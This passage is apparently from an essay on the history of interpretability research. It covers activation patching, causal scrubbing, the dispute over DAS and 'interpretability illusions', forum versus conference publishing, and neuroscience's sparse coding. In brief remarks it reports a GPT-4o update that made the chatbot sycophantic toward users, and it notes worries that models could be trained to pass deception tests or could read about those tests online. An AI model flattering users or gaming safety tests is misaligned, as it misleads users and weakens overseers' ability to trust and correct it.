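1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt.
2. Save the activations of one component, such as an attention head or the neurons of one MLP.
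3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite that component's activations with the saved ones.

If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. If it still answers "Rome", the component may be irrelevant, or other components may have compensated for the change.

Many swaps weaken an answer without reversing it, so researchers also measure how far the model moved. Before a model works out probabilities, it gives every possible next word a raw score called a logit. The difference between two words' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. On the Colosseum prompt, let

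d = logit(Rome) − logit(Paris)

and let d′ be the same difference after the swap. The effect is

effect = 1 − d′/d

If d is 4 and d′ is 1, the effect is 75%. At 100% the model assigns the two cities equal probability, and above 100% it assigns Paris a higher probability than Rome. A negative effect means the swap raised Rome's probability relative to Paris's. Makelov and colleagues average the effect over many prompt pairs.

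### Two starting points in 2020

Jesse Vig and colleagues used swaps of this kind in 2020 to study gender bias in language models. Their approach came from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through something in between. If a drug lowers blood pressure partly by helping patients sleep, a mediation study would estimate how much of the benefit comes through sleep. In a network, the prompt is the cause, the answer is the effect and the component is in between.

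The same year, Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts published a BlackboxNLP workshop paper in which they called the swap an "interchange intervention". They wanted to explain how networks judge whether one sentence follows from another when the sentences involve negation or related words. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this study as an early version of causal abstraction, whose theory Geiger and others developed over the next two years from earlier work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern.

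Saphra and Wiegreffe name these two studies in correcting Neel Nanda's guide, which had credited patching to ROME. ROME's own procedure, causal tracing, is somewhat different. It disrupts the network with random noise, then restores the original activations piece by piece to see which ones bring the answer back.

Nanda soon stopped repeating the mistake. The 2023 paper with Makelov and Lange cites both 2020 studies as sources of the technique, though a footnote still lists "causal tracing" as another name for it. The conference version, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), describes causal tracing as related but distinct. The wrong credit probably harmed beginners more than researchers. Someone who followed it to ROME would have found a method for locating facts, and could easily have missed the Stanford group's work on using swaps to test a complete explanation.

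### Testing a complete explanation

Causal abstraction tests whether a short algorithm predicts what a network will do when researchers interfere with it. For example, a good model completes the prompt "After Mary and John sat down to lunch, John passed the salt to" with "Mary". One possible algorithm finds whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, then outputs the name in the other position.

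Suppose a researcher thinks certain activations hold the result of the first step. She runs the network on the same sentence with "John and Mary" in the opening clause, so that the repeated name comes first, and saves those activations. She then inserts them into a run on the original sentence. The same change in the algorithm makes it output the second name, "John", so the network should also switch to "John" if she is right. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of sentences, on which the network and the algorithm agree.

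Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a related test, *Causal Scrubbing*, in 2022. The researcher again writes the explanation as a diagram of steps and matches each step to part of the network. The procedure then swaps activations in ways that should leave the behaviour unchanged if the explanation is right.

One of Redwood's examples is a network that receives several numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D checks whether either condition holds. Nothing else matters. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass A's check, so A's activations on one can replace its activations on the other. Parts that the explanation leaves out can receive activations from any input at all. The algorithm works backwards from the output and draws new inputs as it goes, and in one experiment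 it combined up to 51 of them in a single run. The score is the share of the network's performance that survives:

recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L is the network's average error, and L_random is the error when researchers shuffle the correct answers.

Redwood applied this method to a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Two partial explanations recovered 88% and 84% of its performance, and a more detailed one that combined them recovered 72%. In a two-layer model, the simple account of induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text, recovered only 35%. The figure rose to 86% after the researchers let the heads compare three consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of one and added further routes for information from the first layer. The difference gives some idea of how much the usual account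 of induction heads leaves out, which advocates of end-to-end explanations had complained about.

| | Causal abstraction | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps | Any swap for which the algorithm predicts a result | Only swaps that should make no difference |
| Rest of the network | Keeps the activations from the original prompt | Receives activations from random inputs where the explanation treats it as irrelevant |
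| Comparison | The network's answer with the algorithm's, case by case | Average performance before and after |

Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing both treat an explanation as a simplified causal diagram of the network, and both check it with activations that the network produced on real inputs. In practice both check only the final output, so an invented intermediate step can pass if it never affects the answer. Under scrubbing, an explanation in which every part of the network matters and carries all the information in the input permits no swaps, so it recovers 100% of the network's performance while explaining nothing. Causal abstraction would still make swaps in that case and could catch wrong predictions, but scrubbing is a stricter test of whatever an explanation leaves out.

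Redwood's post compares causal scrubbing with ablation, causal tracing and another safety group's work on "heuristic explanations", but not with the Stanford papers. When a reader remarked on its resemblance to the Stanford work, someone replied that the algorithm was quite different, although it addressed a related problem. Both comments were reasonable, since Redwood had devised a new test but the Stanford group had already worked out much of the theory around it. Geiger et al. (2025) later described patching, mediation analysis, causal tracing and causal scrubbing in the common language of causal abstraction.

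Few people took up scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, one of its creators, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led Redwood to stop interpretability research a few months afterwards. Shlegeris suspected that others avoided the method partly because it was a nuisance to implement and partly because it made their explanations look bad. Shlegeris also thought the explanations were bad. Another commenter replied that people had used it with decent success on very small models, including one that does modular arithmetic, but Shlegeris's doubts were about larger models.

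### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Swapping a whole component is a crude test if features are directions that cut across neurons. In 2023 Geiger and colleagues therefore introduced distributed alignment search, or DAS, which trains a direction so that swapping activations along it gives the answers that an algorithm predicts. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

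new activations = act_B + (v·act_A − v·act_B) v

Some swaps change only the part of a model's activations that lies along a chosen direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda found that such a swap can produce the expected change in output even when the component it modifies plays no part in the model's normal computation.

Their argument works with just two numbers, (a, b). Suppose a is 1 when a concept is present in the prompt and 0 when it is absent, but nothing later in the network reads a. The output is simply b, and b is 0 for every prompt. Prompt A contains the concept, so its state is (1, 0), and prompt B's state is (0, 0). Now patch from A into B along v = (1, 1)/√2. A's score along v is 1/√2 and B's is 0, so the new state is

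(0, 0) + (1/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (0.5, 0.5)

and the output rises from 0 to 0.5.

| Swapped from A into B | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 |
| a alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| b alone | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

Makelov and colleagues call a "causally disconnected", because changing it never affects the output, and b "dormant", because it could affect the output but doesn't vary. Patching along the diagonal direction takes the difference between the prompts in a and adds half of it to b. A researcher looking only at the last row would conclude that the network stores the concept along this direction and uses it, but no prompt gives b a value of 0.5.

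Real transformers have many dimensions in which this can happen. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues expect the problem wherever one component sends information to a later one and an uninvolved MLP lies between them.

They tested this on sentences like the one about Mary and John, which Kevin Wang and colleagues had already studied in GPT-2 Small. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use the signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute very little. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every attention head and MLP adds its output. They tested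 both on sentences with new names, objects and places.

| Swap | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

The percentages are the average effect defined above. In the MLP, removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of the effect, and swapping the entire MLP slightly strengthened the model's prediction of the right name. In the residual stream, all three swaps worked. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction there, with an even stronger effect. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the direction reveals something the MLP learned in training.

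In a further experiment, the researchers trained a separate direction for each pair of facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, and could make it give the Eiffel Tower's location as Rome. The effect again disappeared without the disconnected part. They showed mathematically that a swap along one direction in an MLP has a counterpart in a small, permanent edit of its weights, and that ROME's edits closely resemble such swaps in a wide range of layers. This could explain how ROME can change a fact by editing a layer where the fact doesn't seem to be stored, as Peter Hase and colleagues had found. An edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

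### The reply from Stanford

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They thought the effects reflected how networks spread information across many neurons, and that a good method should find them.

They had some support for this in the two-number example, which has another diagonal direction, (1, −1)/√2. Patching along it gives (0.5, −0.5) and lowers the output by 0.5, exactly cancelling the effect of the first diagonal. So one can equally say that the network contains two directions that carry the concept and whose effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues had considered this description, but thought it improbable that individually strong features would cancel almost perfectly, especially if nearly every MLP between two communicating components had to contain such a pair. They admitted that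 they had no definition of a "true" explanation to settle the matter.

Wu and colleagues also argued that the test for illusions wrongly rejects correct directions. They used a tiny network from Makelov and colleagues' paper, which turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x) and then outputs twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries the input to the output, so (0, 0, 1) is the obvious correct direction. Patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But part of this direction is disconnected, because lowering the second number by 1 while raising the third by 2 leaves the output unchanged. Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector raises the output only to 1.8. The test would therefore class the correct direction as an illusion.

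The result of this calculation depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires and as Makelov and colleagues' code did. Rescaling turns (0, 0.4, 0.2) into roughly (0, 0.89, 0.45), and the same swap then takes the output all the way to 5. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but the calculation shows that it lessens the problem.

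The rescaled test has a different fault in this network. The output depends on the hidden state along only one direction, so removing the disconnected part of almost any direction leaves that one. The direction that Makelov and colleagues had labelled illusory therefore also passes the test. They had warned that the labels in this example were artificial, because rotating the axes used to describe the hidden state makes the "illusory" direction look like the faithful one.

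The tiny network also differs from the GPT-2 case that mattered, because swapping its whole hidden state changes the output, whereas swapping GPT-2's whole MLP did not produce the desired change. Makelov and colleagues relied on the comparison with the full-MLP swap as well as on removing the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues were still right that a disconnected part doesn't discredit a direction by itself. Activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a direction that captures how they vary will often have a disconnected part.

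Their criticisms of the experiments are stronger. In the test with names, the MLP direction reversed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, against 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues took the 4% to mean that the experiment had found nothing. They objected that the percentage effect can look large when behaviour hardly changes. For example, it is about 50% when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is true, but GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average. Cutting that margin, measured in log-odds, by 46.7% leaves odds of about 6 to 1, a real change even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues pointed out that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three effects of this size would be enough to reverse the answer.

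In the experiments on facts, the directions did reverse the model's answers, but the researchers had trained each direction on a single pair of prompts. Wu and colleagues replied that a direction trained this way may only make the model return the other prompt's answer, and probably wouldn't work for other facts. They wanted researchers to train directions on many examples and test them on different ones, as in the rest of machine learning.

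The experiment that trained its direction properly found one that rarely changed the answer, and the experiment with large changes used poor training. Neither showed that DAS, trained on many examples and judged by how often it reverses answers, would lead a careful researcher to the wrong component. The experiments did show that a swap along a direction can have a sizeable effect through a component the model wasn't using. A dormant route like this can be used to change a model's answer, but anyone explaining how the model normally reaches its answer has to rule it out.

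The two sides agreed about GPT-2 itself. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the name signal, they reached 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP, and concluded that the MLP carried hardly any of it. They also used DAS to refine the earlier account of the attention heads. Accuracy fell most when they left out either of two layer 8 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, but those two heads alone reached less than 20%, which suggests that the signal is spread over many heads.

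### After the exchange

Geiger co-authored both papers. He had given Makelov, Lange and Nanda feedback on the 2023 version, and they thanked him for his "thoughtful pushback on framing and narrative". He then became a co-author of the conference version, which still has "illusion" in its title. That version concedes a point close to one of the Stanford criticisms, that the effect seems strongest when training overfits a small dataset.

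The conference version keeps the 2023 advice to search for directions in the residual stream where possible. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a position has to pass through the residual stream there, so none of it can bypass the swap. The paper also still recommends checking a direction by means other than its effect on the final answer. Makelov and colleagues checked their residual-stream direction by showing that the heads known to send the name signal write to it, and that it closely matches the direction to which the receiving heads are most sensitive.

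Geiger's 2025 framework includes a formal account of "graded faithfulness", which allows an explanation to match a network to some degree instead of being either true or false. This suits the dispute better than the word "illusion" does, but researchers still have to decide which interventions an explanation must predict. For example, the MLP in GPT-2 is irrelevant to the task if they count only swaps of whole components, but it contains two effects that cancel if they allow swaps along any direction.

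More recent criticism extends to ordinary patching of whole components. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, analyse patching as an estimate of a component's "natural indirect effect", a term from the mediation analysis that Vig and colleagues had drawn on in 2020. If Y(x, m) is the output for prompt x when the component has activations m, and M(x) is what the component normally computes for x, then the effect of taking its activations from another prompt x′ is

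Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

Their concern is hidden interactions between components. Suppose a network's output is the product of two components' activations, and both are 0 on one prompt and 1 on another. Patching either component from the second prompt into the first leaves the output at 0, so neither seems to matter. Patching either one from the first prompt into the second lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each seems responsible for the whole answer. How important each component appears therefore depends on which prompt the researcher starts from, even though neither component contains an illusory direction and the network has no dormant route.

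## Publishing on forums or under peer review, and convergence since 2023

Until mid-2023, safety-motivated researchers mostly wrote for one another online and NLP researchers mostly wrote for peer-reviewed conferences, so each group could easily miss the other's work. For example, Redwood Research released causal scrubbing as a forum post, whereas the Stanford group had published its closely related theory in workshop and conference papers.

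### Two sets of readers

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the mechanistic community shared most of its research on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. LessWrong is a discussion site popular with people who worry about advanced AI, and the Alignment Forum is its companion site for technical AI safety research. Members of the community rarely used preprint servers, where academics post papers before review. Many newcomers came from outside machine learning through MATS, a training programme that started in 2021, and presumably picked up the community's publishing habits along with its methods.

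Anthropic published on its own website, Transformer Circuits. Some articles there were long and detailed, like the one on induction heads, and others were only notes. In the note *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) informally discussed how superposition relates to distributed representations, and a LessWrong member posted its introduction on that forum for discussion.

NLP researchers had spent years getting interpretability into conferences, and many had struggled to find an audience before the BlackboxNLP workshops and the ACL interpretability track existed. The December 2023 BlackboxNLP workshop in Singapore received 66 submissions and accepted 29 as full papers and 17 as shorter abstracts (Belinkov, Hao et al., 2023).

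Saphra and Wiegreffe suspect that the mechanistic community mistook NLP researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest. Many of those researchers didn't know that a second interpretability community was growing there.

### Why safety researchers wrote online

Authors can publish a forum post the day they finish it and get replies within hours, whereas a decision on a conference paper takes months. Web pages also suited the material because they could include interactive diagrams. Olah and colleagues published their 2020 work on circuits in Distill, an online journal designed for such diagrams, and Anthropic's site kept much of that style.

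Mechanistic work was also hard to get past reviewers. Machine learning researchers like to see a score improve on a standard benchmark, but early studies of circuits often had no benchmark and described their findings in words and pictures. Supervisors might reasonably have suggested that students work on something easier to publish, for the sake of their careers.

The NLP conferences posed an additional obstacle because ACL requires anonymous submissions, and until 2024 it did not count a paper as anonymous if its authors had posted it under their own names within a month before the deadline or during review. A team that finished two weeks before the deadline therefore had to choose between submitting the paper and posting it. The rule was meant to stop reviewers from favouring famous names, but it did not suit people used to posting results at once. ACL dropped it from the February 2024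 deadline onwards, though it still asked authors not to publicise unreviewed papers too heavily.

Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the rule discouraged the mechanistic community. It probably wasn't the main obstacle, because in October 2024, months after the rule changed, they still reported that ACL venues struggled to attract these researchers.

### Fear of helping to build stronger models

Some safety researchers also chose not to publish because they feared that a better understanding of networks would help companies build more powerful ones before anyone knew how to make them safe. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) examined this worry in a LessWrong post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, and collected opinions from colleagues.

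Hobbhahn and Chan saw several ways interpretability could speed up AI progress. Making a network easier to read might also improve its performance, although they knew of no case. Good tools might let engineers adjust a model and check the result more quickly. A discovery might also give someone an idea for a better model, and this had already happened. Two papers on new model designs had named induction heads as a core motivation, and their authors confirmed it.

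The shortage of other examples didn't reassure Hobbhahn and Chan much, because they expected tools that became more useful for safety to also become more useful for building stronger models. Interpretability might have been harmless only because it was not yet much use for anything. Their smaller worries were that companies might train models to pass the best tests for deception if researchers published them, that future models might read about the tests online, and that nobody could take back a result once it was on the internet.

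Even so, they thought publication was good by default. Making AI safe would probably take many people building on one another's work, and private documents exclude anyone without the right connections. Newcomers need published work to get noticed, and academics need it for their careers. People also explain and check their findings more carefully when they know strangers will read them. Hobbhahn and Chan thought mechanistic interpretability especially suited academic conferences, because it was less speculative than other safety research and overlapped with established fields.

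They therefore recommended sharing riskier findings with smaller audiences. A researcher could share a risky finding in a private document with a few trusted people, and a safer one on the forums, on a preprint server or at a major conference, in order of increasing readership. Fundamental insights into how networks work needed the most caution. Probes seemed less dangerous, and the discovery of another circuit hardly dangerous at all. One drawback is that academics would be least likely to hear about the results that mattered most to them.

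Their colleagues disagreed about how openly to share research. Nate Soares wanted a large community, if people could coordinate one, whose members would share research freely with each other, keep it from outsiders and promise not to use it to build stronger models. Lucius Bushnaq thought real safety would require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. Bushnaq expected such knowledge to hugely increase capabilities too, and wanted organisations to prepare for secrecy early, perhaps with honour-based confidentiality agreements. Casper replied that it is often better not to do work that is too risky to publish, and that many techniques for making networks more interpretable make them perform worse. Nanda wanted a large field with plenty of academics, and thought beginners in particular worried far too much.

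In the comments on the post, an academic at the University of Melbourne argued that colleagues were going to publish something in any case, and that interpretability was better than the work on stronger models they would otherwise do. Another commenter called prestige from researchers who build such models "drinking from a poisoned well", because those researchers would reward whatever helped them most. A third quoted the blogger 1a3orn, who compared interpretability tools to early cars, which their users improved through thousands of small changes.

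That comparison shows that the disagreement depends partly on what form the solution takes. A closed group might be able to guard a single great insight without much loss, but secrecy would prevent the improvements that make widely used software tools good.

In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan recalled that the 2023 post was prompted partly by H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), a language model design that replaces most of the transformer's attention with a different mechanism. H3's designers drew on the work on induction heads. The case study doubted that H3 would bring dangerous AI much closer, but still concluded that researchers should not publish most good interpretability work. Two years later, Christopher Potts of Stanford listed H3 among the achievements of interpretability. Potts and the case study agreed that interpretability had contributed to H3, but differed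 over whether that was good or bad, which depends on how dangerous one thinks faster progress in AI is.

The people who favoured publishing mostly prevailed. Chan helped organise an open academic workshop in 2024, and staff at Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn co-founded, led a large joint review of the field's open problems. Concern about publishing remains, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* lists capability gains among the risks of the research.

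### What the separation did to citations

In his 2023 forum essay, Casper reported often hearing safety researchers advise juniors to start projects rather than spend much time on the literature. He agreed that nothing replaces practical experience, but thought this advice was likely to create blind spots. Some people in the community also spoke a little dismissively of "traditional interpretability". The community's short reading lists made the blind spots larger.

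Casper also cited a 2022 survey of interpretability that he had co-written as evidence that the community's interests were narrow. Of its 21 subsections on different kinds of method, only one was about circuits, and only four relied in significant part on work from the safety community. This is a rough measure, because Casper and his co-authors chose the categories. It also reflects the community's range better than its output, because one subsection may cover far more papers than another. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the same survey when they say that the mechanistic community accounts for much of the recent growth in interpretability research.

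One of Casper's examples was a 2022 paper by Collin Burns and colleagues, who trained a classifier on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones without labels, a method they called "contrast-consistent search". Casper thought "contrastive probing" would have been a better name, and noted that the paper didn't discuss the literature on probes, although other researchers had already trained probes without labels. The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, so peer review didn't necessarily prevent such omissions. The reviewers may not have known the NLP work on probes either.

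NLP researchers noticed more omissions of earlier work once the mechanistic community began publishing at conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote several complaints. Yoav Artzi, for example, said that one apparent discovery reminded him of a 2014 paper by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg and was probably not new. In 2024 Tim Davidson found it exciting and concerning to watch mechanistic researchers rediscover that networks can arrange concepts along curved shapes. He recommended earlier work that would let them "skip some steps".

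Forum readers sometimes caught such omissions, as one did when Redwood's post on causal scrubbing left out the Stanford papers, but only after publication and only if someone who knew the literature happened to be reading. Academics had little reason to look for precedents on the forums, since blog posts usually don't count as research in their careers.

### Meeting in the same rooms

Belinkov had appealed online to the mechanistic community to submit papers to NLP conferences, arguing that common venues would help the whole field even if people disagreed about methods. At the December 2023 BlackboxNLP workshop, he and his co-organisers held a panel on mechanistic interpretability and invited members of that community to discuss the divide. There, Nanda conceded that the community had begun to submit to general machine learning conferences but not to NLP ones.

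Some of these researchers had already met in May 2023 at a two-day conference, with sign-up through MIT's *Artificial Neuroscience Conference Registration*. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe it as invitation-only, but also list it among the meetings where long-standing NLP interpretability researchers spoke.

The first mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML took place in Vienna on 27 July 2024. Nanda advertised it to safety researchers on the Alignment Forum in *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), and his fellow organisers included Chan, Geiger and Mor Geva, an NLP researcher at Tel Aviv University. The workshop page from ICML (2024) lists 93 accepted papers. The organisers wrote there that much of the research was still happening in "relatively disparate circles", and that industry and academia used slightly different notation and terms. The panellists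 were Saphra, Geiger, Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind.

The page is evidence of change. It credits activation patching to the 2020 and 2021 work by Vig, Geiger and their colleagues as well as to ROME, whereas Nanda's guide had named only ROME two years earlier. It also raises the question of whether mechanistic methods can beat simpler ones such as fine-tuning in a "fair fight", a comparison NLP researchers had already been demanding. But everything it cites about artificial networks dates from 2020 or later, so it omits the early probing papers and their lessons about baselines.

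Three weeks later, David Bau and Max Tegmark brought researchers together for a one-day workshop at Northeastern University in Boston. According to NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* (2024), Tegmark moderated a panel on how the research could help AI safety, and Bau moderated one on the state of the field with Belinkov, Martin Wattenberg and Byron Wallace. Nanda and Geiger also appeared together on NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2024), at a workshop about intervening in large models.

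The New England series has since drawn in more people who had doubted that "mechanistic" meant anything new. NEMI (2025) lists Jacob Andreas, who had joked about researchers reinventing probing, among its four senior organisers, along with Hima Lakkaraju, known for work on explainable AI, and Najoung Kim, a BlackboxNLP organiser. Lee Sharkey, lead author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave the opening keynote. NEMI (2026) lists Saphra on the senior committee for the third meeting, at Boston University. *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026) reports more than 100 submissions and nearly 300 attendees, some from Britain and the Netherlands.

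The machine learning workshops have grown too. Over 600 people attended the mechanistic interpretability workshop at NeurIPS in 2025, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for its successor at ICML in Seoul in July 2026. Olah gave a talk there by video link, *Reflections on Interpretability* (2025). The first BlackboxNLP workshop had drawn a similar number of sign-ups, so large audiences for interpretability are not new. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned their programme around the dispute between "ambitious" reverse engineering and the "pragmatic" approach that Google DeepMind's team had adopted. That dispute divides the mechanistic community, and both academic and safety-motivated researchers can take either side.

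These workshops are a compromise between a forum and a conference, because researchers get outside criticism without waiting for approval to share their results. Reviewers for the 2024 ICML workshop judged papers without knowing who had written them, but the workshop was "non-archival", so acceptance didn't count as formal publication and authors could still submit the same paper to a conference. The 2026 workshop welcomed unfinished work as well as papers that ICML had already accepted for its main conference (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026).

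### The "Open Problems" review

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is the clearest joint statement so far. Sharkey and colleagues wrote it for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and released it in January 2025. Of its 29 authors, 13 listed a nonprofit or independent research group as their affiliation, nine a university and seven a company. Six of the 13 worked at Apollo Research, which combined the co-authors' views, and the review includes a caveat that individual co-authors may not agree with all of it.

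That September the review came out in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal. Five years earlier, some of the people who wrote it would probably have only posted it on a website.

The review also cites more widely than the early papers on circuits did. On polysemantic neurons, Sharkey and colleagues credit 2015 work on image networks as well as Olah's 2017 article, and they trace the underlying idea to Geoffrey Hinton in 1981. They cite Saphra and Wiegreffe on the cultural meaning of "mechanistic".

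They also include the NLP tradition by dividing the field into reverse engineering and "concept-based interpretability", which starts with a concept, such as plural subjects, and looks for the parts of the network that represent it. Under this division, probing is part of the field.

The list of authors is less mixed than it looks from the numbers. Several of the nine university authors, such as Tegmark and Bau, were already close to the mechanistic community, and the list does not include Saphra, Wiegreffe or any of the NLP researchers whose complaints they collected. However, Geva and Geiger have strong roots in NLP, and Casper, a frequent critic of the safety community, also took part.

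### Whether safety should remain the goal

In August 2025 Anthropic and Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability research, invited academics and company researchers to a meeting called "Interpretability: the next 5 years". Participants wrote short discussion papers. Potts, a linguist who helped develop causal abstraction, publicly posted a draft of his paper, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), before the meeting. He wanted to understand why colleagues so often dismissed his field.

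Potts had answers to most of their objections. To people who think networks are too complicated to understand, he replied that biologists don't give up on systems that nobody designed, and AI researchers built the networks themselves. To those who say interpretability never improves anything, he pointed to a 2013 study by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who designed a record-breaking image classifier using a new way of attributing decisions to parts of an image. He also cited H3 as an example.

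Potts had no such answer to the objection that interpretability isn't helping with safety. He thought most of the gains in safety had come from testing models' behaviour, adjusting their training and designing the surrounding software well. His example was an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the chatbot extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People noticed the problem from the chatbot's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's later training and its instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had found a circuit responsible.

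Potts ended by recommending that interpretability researchers do deeper theoretical work, study phenomena that people care about, produce more concrete improvements to models, and "diversify away from AI safety".

Goodfire's essay *On Optimism for Interpretability*, from the same year, begins with the same episode and draws the opposite lesson. It points out that OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that something was "off", but had no way to follow up. Tools for tracing a vague suspicion to a change inside the model might have helped them find the cause before the public did. Goodfire agrees with Dario Amodei that there is "a race between interpretability and model intelligence", so safety is the reason for urgency.

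The episode can't settle the matter. Potts is right that interpretability played no known part in the repair, and Goodfire is describing tools that didn't exist at the time. The auditing game at Anthropic is better evidence for interpretability's value, though access to the training data may have helped the teams more than interpretability did.

The two positions are also closer than Potts's slogan suggests. He said that if he were personally responsible for judging a model's risks, he would rely on behavioural testing for now but invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expected behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rose and situations became more adversarial. Safety researchers give much the same reason for studying a model's internals. Goodfire, meanwhile, already has goals other than safety, including debugging ordinary products and extracting biological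 knowledge from a model trained on genomes.

Researchers still disagree about how the field should direct its effort and present itself. Goodfire guessed in 2025 that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. If so, every project in linguistics or genomics takes people away from a safety problem that may have a deadline. Potts hoped that wider aims would attract more people and ease the shortage. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that many people in AI safety question the value of mechanistic interpretability, and that some of the field's generous funding could disappear if they turned against it. A field with the wider aims Potts recommends would be better able to survive that loss. But safety concerns brought in much of the money and many of the researchers, and a field that played them down might lose both sooner.

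### What still separates them

Topics have crossed between the communities more easily than papers have. *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (Belinkov, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) includes a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, a method that Anthropic helped popularize. Aaron Mueller, one of the editors, also gave a keynote at that year's New England workshop. But mechanistic researchers still tend to send their best work elsewhere. In a course from Bau's laboratory, doctoral students from other subjects join computer scientists to study how language models represent concepts from those subjects, and the teams aim to publish at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML (Northeastern University, 2026). The course page doesn't mention an ACL conference, although the research is about language models.

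The two communities also differ in how much they draw on linguistics. NLP researchers often use linguistic theory to decide what to look for in a model. Some also use automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines, to determine which language patterns a type of network can recognise. In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe called both interests niche but growing in the mechanistic community. Potts thinks interpretability is creating new opportunities in linguistics and cognitive science, but the 2026 New England panel on interpretability and other disciplines concentrated on the natural sciences.

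The web also remains an important place to publish. The essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" appeared there in October 2026, and company researchers can still announce a result without approval from a journal or conference.

Company secrecy may be the hardest difference to remove. Olah tried to interest academics in superposition in his 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, partly because they could study it without much computing power. Shared software and small open models have made many other questions accessible to them too. Wu and colleagues, for example, could run their own experiments to dispute the "interpretability illusion" because anyone can download GPT-2. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't release the weights of their leading models, so outsiders who doubt a finding about one of these models can't inspect its activations.

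## What neuroscience gave interpretability, in methods and in warnings

Neuroscientists can record only some of a brain's cells, and only for limited periods. They developed methods for making sense of these partial records, and interpretability researchers have adopted several of those methods, including the one behind sparse autoencoders. Two researchers also tried neuroscience's methods on a computer chip that they could record completely, and the methods didn't explain how the chip worked.

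### Sparse coding and the visual cortex

Many neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, respond to an edge or stripe of a particular angle and width in one small part of the visual field. These neurons are called simple cells. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, a 1996 paper by Olshausen and Field at Cornell, tested a possible reason for this. They guessed that a few elements from a large set are enough to describe any natural scene, and that simple cells might be the elements in that set.

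To test this, they wrote a program that looks for the description of an image with the lowest cost:

E = Σₓ,ᵧ [I(x,y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x,y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

I(x,y) is the brightness of the pixel at position (x,y). Each φᵢ is a small picture from the set, and aᵢ is how strongly the description uses it. Adding up the pictures at those strengths approximates the image, and the first half of the formula totals the squared errors. The second half adds a penalty for every picture in use. One version of the penalty is S(x) = log(1 + x²), and σ sets its scale. With σ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 for a single picture at strength 1 and 0.81 for two pictures at strength 0.71, which carry the same total energy. Minimizing the formula therefore favors descriptions that rely on a few pictures. The constant λ sets how much weight the penalty has relative to accuracy.

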